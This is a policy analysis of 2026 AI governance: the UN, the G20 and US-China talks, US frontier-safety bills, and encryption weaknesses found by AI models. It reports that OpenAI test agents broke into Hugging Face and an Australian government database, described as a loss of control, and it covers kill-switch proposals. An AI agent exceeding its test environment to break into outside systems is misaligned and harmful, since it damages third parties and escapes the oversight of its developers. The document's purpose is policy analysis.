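South Korea also wants to be an AI power, but in January 2026 a law took effect there that requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to manage risks throughout a model's life and monitor for safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. It evidently wanted the information more than the power to punish. California can fine a developer up to fifty times as much for one violation, while Japan's 2025 law has no penalties.

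### The Security Council hears the warning

In September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN secretary-general had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

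On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency, had to explain why these dangers were a matter of international peace and security, the Council's area of responsibility. It argued that AI makes it easier to get knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Two recent events helped France's case. A UN scientific panel had published an account of the Hugging Face attack as the Assembly opened, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

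The Council heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, and Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole," according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The speakers asked for more specific measures than the 2023 extinction statement had. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for sharing newly found flaws.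 Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify each other's compliance.

Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe. Six days later, OpenAI signed the White House accord, which does not require such evidence.

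Amodei's proposal is the most practical of these because governments don't have to agree about extinction to adopt it. Nearly every state has already renounced biological weapons by treaty. But that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program after joining it. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would have the same problem unless it included verification.

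The governments could have given the same answers before the summer's break-ins. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," according to the Center on International Cooperation. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that Russia's representative agreed that human control came first but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Because the session was a briefing, the Council had no resolution to vote on. Any future resolution would need the United States, China and Russia not to veto it.

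### Washington's request to the G20

Kratsios had already taken this position at the New Delhi summit, where he said that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI." On 1 September the United States, which chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2026, took the same message to a meeting of the group's commerce and technology ministers in North Carolina. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official as saying that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI.

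The request concerned institutions, not any particular rule. Pixel Magazine's *EUA levam ao G20 uma cruzada contra regras globais para a IA* (2026) argued that this made it more effective, because global rules need a body to write them. Altman, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk were on the guest list. Canada signaled that it wanted the opposite.

The American position has a reasonable defense. A global regulator would give China and Russia a say in when American companies launch their products, and anyone verifying a frontier model would need access to information that is very valuable to spies. International bodies are also slow, while frontier models in 2026 changed every few months.

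But other countries are already subject to another government's control of frontier AI. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable in June, users in Canada and India also lost access, and no foreign government had any part in the decision. An ally could fairly conclude that the United States objects more to sharing control of AI with other governments than to the controls themselves.

The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the themes. The group works by consensus, so the United States alone can keep a new body out of the final statement. Britain takes over the presidency for 2027, which will let Andy Burnham put his proposed global standards on the agenda, but the United States could still veto the result.

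### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The US and China, which oppose each other at the UN, made more progress in direct talks. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

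Bessent, who led the economic talks with China, described the plan on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. One aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." If an American company's test agent got into a Chinese power grid, for example, Chinese officers might take it for a US military attack, and a quick call could prevent that mistake.

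A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staffing the channel is easier than making sure the US government knows about the incidents it would need to pass on, because no federal law obliged OpenAI to report July's break-in. China has the four-hour rule for reporting serious cyber incidents, at least when the victim is Chinese, so Beijing could sometimes learn of a break-in by an American AI agent before the White House did.

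Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC he and Xi favored at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum was. The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened its limits on advanced AI chip sales to China.

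### Do rivals refuse to slow down?

American opponents of safety rules often say that China will race ahead whatever the United States does. Trump went further on the morning of Xi's September visit, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and adding, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Hours later Xi said publicly that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted as some openness to setting boundaries.

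So Trump's description does not match what Xi says, though it is closer to what China does. No Chinese leader has offered to delay a model or limit a training run, and China's adoption targets call for using more AI sooner. A slowdown would also hurt China less than the country in the lead, because China is behind and short of chips. Xi therefore has a selfish reason to favor restraint, and would probably give the same speech even if his government intended to race.

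Two governments may race only because each doubts that the other will be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each values both being careful at 4, racing against a careful rival at 3, both racing at 2, and being careful while the other races at 0. A government that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p expects 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing. Being careful is the better choice if p is above two-thirds. Both governments prefer to be careful together, so inspections and shared test results can change the outcome by raising p.

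If racing against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing rises to 3p + 2. That is more than 4p at every value of p, so trust alone would not make caution the better choice. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, would help. People who say China will never slow down are assuming these payoffs, usually without giving a reason. Someone who believes a race could end in extinction should doubt that winning it is worth 5.

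China's domestic rules are evidence against a cruder version of the claim, that any regulation makes a country lose the AI race. Chinese developers have had to pass an assessment before public launch since 2023, yet they produced R1 and the strongest open models. The assessments take time, even though they are mostly about politics. The United States took Fable off the market in June and was still ahead of China in September.

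American speeches give Chinese officials better grounds for the same suspicion. Kratsios told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Trump has called the danger a hoax. An adviser in Beijing who argued for caution would have to explain why the Americans would also be cautious, and could cite only a two-page voluntary accord and a promise to answer the phone.

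## Congress in 2026: from hearings to bills that could block a model

A federal law would reassure foreign governments more than a two-page accord, because companies could not drop the law when it became inconvenient. Congress has held hearings on frontier AI since Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023. By early December 2026 it had not passed a law on frontier safety, but its members had written several bills that would let the government block a model.

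### Why years of hearings produced no law

On 29 September, the day Trump and six executives signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a safety bill. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, and required developers to give the board each new model at least 45 days before release. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass quickly if no senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, so the bill did not pass, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges."

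Cruz also chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles many AI bills. A chair decides whether a bill gets a markup, the meeting where members amend it and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which proposed an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department, went to the committee in December 2024 and died when that Congress ended a few weeks later. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee has jurisdiction over much of AI policy, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

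Bills that get through committee can also stall, because party leaders control the time for debates and votes. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had got an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, but it never became law. In September 2026 they were working on a successor with Cruz. Thune thought it was the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would get "any traction," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote, which left little hope for bills from senators who don't control the schedule.

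House Speaker Mike Johnson was less interested in legislation. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies in mid-September. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Johnson planned no action on AI before the House left for a six-week recess that ran past the election. After the White House lunch, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation.

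Trump's opposition made floor time look like a waste, since he could veto whatever passed. But he wanted Congress to replace the state AI laws, and in November 2025 had called for "one Federal Standard." Cruz also wanted any federal bill to address those laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws, known as preemption, if the federal standard was too weak. Some conservatives objected too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) concluded that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. Preemption was therefore the most obvious thing to offer Republican leaders in exchange for safety rules, but also the most likely reason for a bill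 to lose Democratic votes.

The influence of industry spending is harder to assess. A member of Congress from a competitive district would have noticed the money behind Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund. But Johnson and Cruz had other reasons to oppose strict rules, and AI money also funded campaigns that supported such rules. The spending may have mattered most to members with no strong view, for whom doing nothing was safest.

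### Two bills in the week of the Hugging Face disclosure

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first broad proposal of 2026 on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

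The 269-page draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that many of these duties closely tracked state laws. The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, more than six times its budget, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours.

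On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, House members unveiled two bills. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown. In *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, Baeza Garcia (2026) linked the bill directly to the attack. A switch would not have helped much that month, because OpenAI's staff could already stop the tests but for days did not know that they needed to.

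The other bill was Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which grew out of their June draft. The printed text is time-stamped the morning after OpenAI's announcement, so its sponsors must have written most of it before they knew who was behind the attack. The proposal was ready before the crisis, as Kingdon's theory would suggest.

The bill fit the attack better than California's law did, because it counted any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, noted that the reporting deadline had dropped from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

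FRONTIER classified developers by revenue and AI spending as well as computing. It defined a "large" developer as one with revenue above $50 million over three years and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period, so the bill would cover a company that spent heavily before it earned much. A "very large" developer had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers would have to hire a government-licensed private evaluator, called an independent verification organization, to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

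The bill defined "acceptable" as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition permits a lot of risk. If an evaluator expected $50 billion in benefits from a model, it would pass even with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss would be only $10 billion. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk well, and the developer will have the more detailed forecast of benefits.

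Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, its release or its use inside the company, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary determination alone. A 90-day final order would require a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk," and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

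The bill's "imminent" condition is weaker than it sounds. The bill defined an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," so only the risk has to be close, not the catastrophe itself. A model that could help someone make a virus and goes on sale in five weeks would arguably qualify.

Section 8 would also have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This would have given companies some protection from improvised measures like the June export order on Anthropic's Fable. But the protection would have been incomplete, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified that order by the danger of foreign military use, and a future secretary could have done the same.

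The weakest part of the bill was the office that would implement it. The bill mentions the official in charge, an undersecretary of commerce for AI security, in a list of definitions, and one critique is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill's first version would also have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Its sponsors were targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

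### September: more bills and no votes

The extinction warnings of September 2026 revived the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed in 2025. The bill would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department testing program before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The program would also evaluate the risk of loss of control. That September, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it."

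Bernie Sanders went much further, announcing a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), an unpublished draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block models, and preempt state laws. None of these bills reached a vote before the election.

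### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published the confidential text of a bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating in Congress. Dario Amodei had spent September asking governments to regulate the most capable models, so safety advocates had expected a strong bill, and many were furious with this one.

The draft let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model. The court would decide every question "without deference"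 to the department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

The main difference from FRONTIER is that Anthropic's draft lets the company keep selling until a judge agrees with the government, whereas under FRONTIER the secretary acts first and the company appeals. The side with the burden of proof will often lose when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually is with biological risk.

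The evaluators in Anthropic's draft would also have been weaker. They had to register with the department but could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and the draft overrode state laws on frontier AI. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called this rigidity indefensible in a company that expects AI to advance so fast. Hashim also thought some parts improved on FRONTIER, including provisions on security, failed containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

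Hashim thought the draft was the work of a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted, and that is probably right. After the Pentagon's blacklisting and the Fable order, Anthropic wanted a judge involved before officials could act against it again. But the same protection would apply when a fair official tried to stop a reckless developer. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

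### Three bills at the end of the year

Congress had three stronger proposals by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though the two were still talking. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Maloy, from Utah, was the only Republican behind any of the three.

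Hashim, Irwin and Ford found in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Six months earlier, preemption of state laws had been the core of the bargain in the Great American AI Act.

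| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model, and on what proof | License to release? | State laws | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private evaluators; the July text licenses them | July text: commerce secretary, on a preliminary determination for 45 days, then a written finding | No | July text overrides frontier safety laws; December version keeps stronger ones | July text: frameworks and audits due a year after enactment |
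| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce proves an imminent risk | No | Overrides frontier safety laws | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The new regulator, by withholding approval | Yes | Keeps stronger ones | Approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | No, but models must meet federal standards | Keeps stronger ones | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

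The four proposals would handle the invented virus case from the first section differently. In that case, the company has a worrying but uncertain test result five weeks before launch. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the secretary could stop the launch for 45 days while scientists checked the result. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to convince a judge, and they would probably fail because careful scientists would still be hedging about the evidence. MONITOR would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it. Under SAFE, a government evaluator working inside the company might have seen the result before the head of safety decided whom to call.

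SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then try to recover its costs without waiting for a regulator.

### Limits on the pace of AI, and an 18-month wait

SAFE is the first of these bills to directly address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It would let CAISI require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, presumably including computing, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

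Limiting inputs is easier because inspectors can count chips. But such a limit, like a computing threshold, weakens as algorithms become more efficient. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem but requires a reliable way to measure them, and a developer may learn that a model exceeds the limit only after training it. The regulator would probably need both kinds of limit, with the oversight rule as a backstop.

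The bill's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, the first models that had to meet SAFE's standards would handle tasks about twelve times as long as the models Congress had in mind when it voted could. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, most of its duties would begin in January 2029, the month he leaves office.

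Some delay is unavoidable because the government would have to write the standards, take public comments and hire evaluators to work inside several companies. But the July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to write their main rules. SAFE's sponsors could have the simplest duties, such as incident reports, take effect that quickly and leave the harder ones for later.

### Public opinion and the new majority

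Polls suggest that most Americans favor rules for AI, though the answers depend on the question. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. When Gallup asked about a tradeoff in April and May 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

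Both polls predate the break-ins and the extinction warnings. In December 2026 Transformer published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. These results should worry politicians who promise no regulation at all. They are much weaker evidence of support for any one bill, since a person who wants "rules" may be thinking of a published safety report, a license or a ban on chatbots for children. People can also favor rules without basing their vote on the issue.

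Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November and will take over in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, including the MONITOR Act, introduced a month earlier. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it will have to go through the legislative process from the start.

The new majority can do a good deal without the president's agreement. Democrats will chair the committees, so they can schedule markups that Cruz and his House counterparts did not schedule, and subpoena companies for test results and incident records. Lieu has suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI. Democrats can also add safety provisions and more money for CAISI to annual defense or spending bills, which Trump could veto only by holding up money he wants.

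They cannot make a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The House may be the harder place to override Trump, because a bill that passed with 60 senators and 218 representatives would need seven more votes in the Senate and 72 more in the House. The Senate voted almost unanimously against a moratorium on state AI laws, so large majorities on AI are possible, but senators who agree that states should keep their laws may not agree on a federal one.

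A deal with Trump is more likely than a veto override. He could accept modest testing rules in exchange for the single national standard he has wanted since 2025, but Democrats have less reason to offer that standard now than they did in June.

### Should the government be able to block a release?

The best case for a legal power to block models is that the government already has a say in releases. The Center for American Progress described the reported "green light" for GPT-5.6 as formalizing government approval for releases. Without a law, the government would probably still be able to block models, but without the written reasons, time limit and appeal that the July version of FRONTIER offered.

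A binding power also helps developers who want to be careful. A company that delays a dangerous model now may lose customers to a rival whose model is just as dangerous, whereas a law can make both wait. And the release of an open model cannot be undone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told Senate leaders in September that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. Officials can learn of a danger from reports, but they need the power to delay a release if the developer refuses to wait.

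Opponents can reply that the government showed in the summer of 2026 how it would use the power. The Fable order rested on what looks like a minor jailbreak, and a court found that the administration that issued it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. A secretary who can stop any model for 45 days on a preliminary determination can ruin a product launch before a judge hears the case. The threat alone could persuade a company to drop a lawsuit or stop criticizing the president.

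They can add that wrongly blocking a model also harms people. While a strong hacking model is blocked, defenders cannot use it to patch their software, and attackers may get a comparable Chinese model within months. Tests before release are also not good enough to support confident decisions, so officials would make many mistakes, both blocking models they should allow and allowing models they should block.

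The danger of abuse is the most serious of these objections, but it is an argument about how to draft the power. Congress could let the secretary stop a model for a week or two and require a judge's approval for anything longer. That would partly address Anthropic's and Cruz's concern for independent judges while still letting the government act before it wins in court. The judge should require credible evidence of danger, not proof that a catastrophe is about to happen. The versions that cover models in internal use are stronger, because a power limited to public releases would have missed the July break-ins, which came from tests inside OpenAI.

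## December 2026: private disclosures about encryption and a response within days

While members of Congress were writing bills that could stop a dangerous model, the NSA had reportedly already persuaded AI companies, without any new law, to stop research on breaking encryption. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption already in use. By the next day, British and Australian agencies were also urging organizations to upgrade. Officials had been discussing the problem with the companies since the summer.

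### What encryption protects, and for how long

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists several things encryption protects, including bank logins, private calls and chats, Wi-Fi networks and city power grids.

When a browser first connects to a bank, the two computers share no secret key, so they use public-key cryptography to agree on one even if someone is eavesdropping. This depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, a computer instantly multiplies two enormous prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same job using a different mathematical problem and shorter keys. Both methods can also produce digital signatures,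 which prove that a software update comes from its maker.

A large enough quantum computer could undo both calculations, but nobody has built one. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines post-quantum cryptography as a family of algorithms designed to withstand such machines. These algorithms run on ordinary computers and replace both calculations with other mathematical problems. NIST published the first US standards for them in 2024.

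The upgrade is urgent even without a working attack, because a spy can copy an encrypted message now and read it later. Suppose a diplomat sends a cable in December 2026 that must stay secret until 2051. If a practical attack arrives in 2035, anyone who kept a copy can read the cable 16 years too early. New equipment at the embassy in 2030 would not protect the cable, because the stolen copy would still have the old encryption. Digital signatures are less exposed, because someone who learns to forge one in 2035 cannot use it to log in to a bank in 2026.

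### Two sets of discoveries

On 30 November, two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a new way to attack lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic had shown the work two weeks earlier to outside cryptographers, whose panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its assessment the same day as Anthropic's results. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack, whose scale the panel called "galactic," needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than older attacks that were already impractical.

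Cryptographers cared about the attack because the work it requires grows so slowly as keys get longer. In an invented example, if breaking a key of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 512 to 1,024 multiplies the work by 2⁵¹². If it takes n raised to the power log₂ n, the same doubling raises the work from 2⁸¹ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, only about 500,000 times more. The real attack starts from a vastly higher number of steps, but its work grows in this second, "quasi-polynomial" way, so longer keys would add less protection against it than designers had assumed. According to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices." The results did not break any standard, as Ryan (2026) also concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

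The other discoveries remain secret. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

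The secret discoveries give officials a reason to abandon old systems quickly, but an official who had read only about the lattice attack might prefer to wait for a better replacement. CIRG advised against waiting, because breaking the old systems would take a much smaller quantum computer than the lattice attack requires. It also recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics, and systems whose owners can quickly replace a method that fails.

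### Private talks, then public statements

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks had been going on since summer. If the summer talks already covered the weaknesses that the agencies announced in December, officials waited at least ten weeks before warning anyone else. Outsiders cannot work out the actual delay because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the dates and say only that they reported their findings "promptly".

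| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14412 to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography |
| Summer | Companies and the administration discuss code-breaking by AI in private |
| 1 October | The NSA announces post-quantum measures for national security systems |
| October and November | Anthropic and then Google reportedly pause research on code-breaking |
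| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its lattice results |
| 2 December | Three US agencies disclose that there are other discoveries; the NSA calls for faster migration; eight technology companies support it |
| 3 December | NIST publishes its statement |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the discoveries were theirs |

In their 2 December statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use." The agencies judged, "in consultation with these technology companies," that this cryptography faced no "immediate and widespread threat." They named neither the companies nor the cryptography.

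The same day, the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their migration. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, under the accompanying guidance, operators were to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved for these systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken those methods. For systems that could not yet change, it suggested that RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys might serve as a stopgap.

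Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle announced that they "strongly support" the move to post-quantum systems. Several of them sell cloud services that customers might buy as part of an upgrade, but Anthropic and OpenAI also moved the deadline for their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

NIST (2026) followed with a statement on Thursday evening. It said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and said cryptographers should reconsider how long the older methods would remain safe.

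Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported that British and Australian agencies were also calling for faster adoption. Neither country has much control over the American companies, but they didn't need it to act on this warning, because a British hospital, for example, can start upgrading its encryption without knowing what the flaw is.

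### Mixed messages

Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare." In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information," but the joint statement reported no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two accounts, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

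Both descriptions could be accurate, because a discovery can endanger secrets that must last for decades without helping anyone steal from a bank in the near term. But the agencies did not explain this, and the timing added to the confusion. Anthropic's lattice papers had been in the news for two days, and the companies took three more days to confirm that the warning concerned something else.

Experts offered their own advice and guesses. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that they agreed there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should upgrade quickly anyway. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected their conflicting accounts. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of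 Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and advised everyone to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that the secret might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was "broken," but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a method broken if an attack on it is faster than it should be, even if the attack is still too slow to use.

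Bitcoin, whose payments depend on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply. Soghoian also worried that panic would lead to rushed upgrades that take down important systems. That risk is a good reason to tell people more, since a company that doesn't know which cryptographic method is weak has to rush to upgrade all of them.

### Why this warning reached the end of the chain

Receiving the warning was the easiest of the five steps leading to a government's response. The companies had been dealing with the NSA and CAISI all year, so they knew whom to tell and didn't need a hotline or a whistleblower.

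The claims were also unusually easy to check. An official who doubts an attack on public-key cryptography can create a key, give the company the public half and see whether it returns the secret half. If the attack needs too much computation at full size, the official can try it on shorter keys and measure how the computation grows with key length. Testing a claim that a model would help novices make a virus takes months of work with human volunteers and may still be inconclusive. The NSA, which says it is the country's largest employer of mathematicians, had people who could check the encryption claims. Nobody has said which checks it ran, and an assessment made "in consultation" with the companies was not wholly independent.

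Responsibility for the repairs was also clear. The NSA sets requirements for national security systems, CISA helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators, and NIST writes the civilian standards. It was less clear who should explain the danger to the public. NIST spoke last, and Soghoian pointed out that its statement did not appear to address the secret discoveries.

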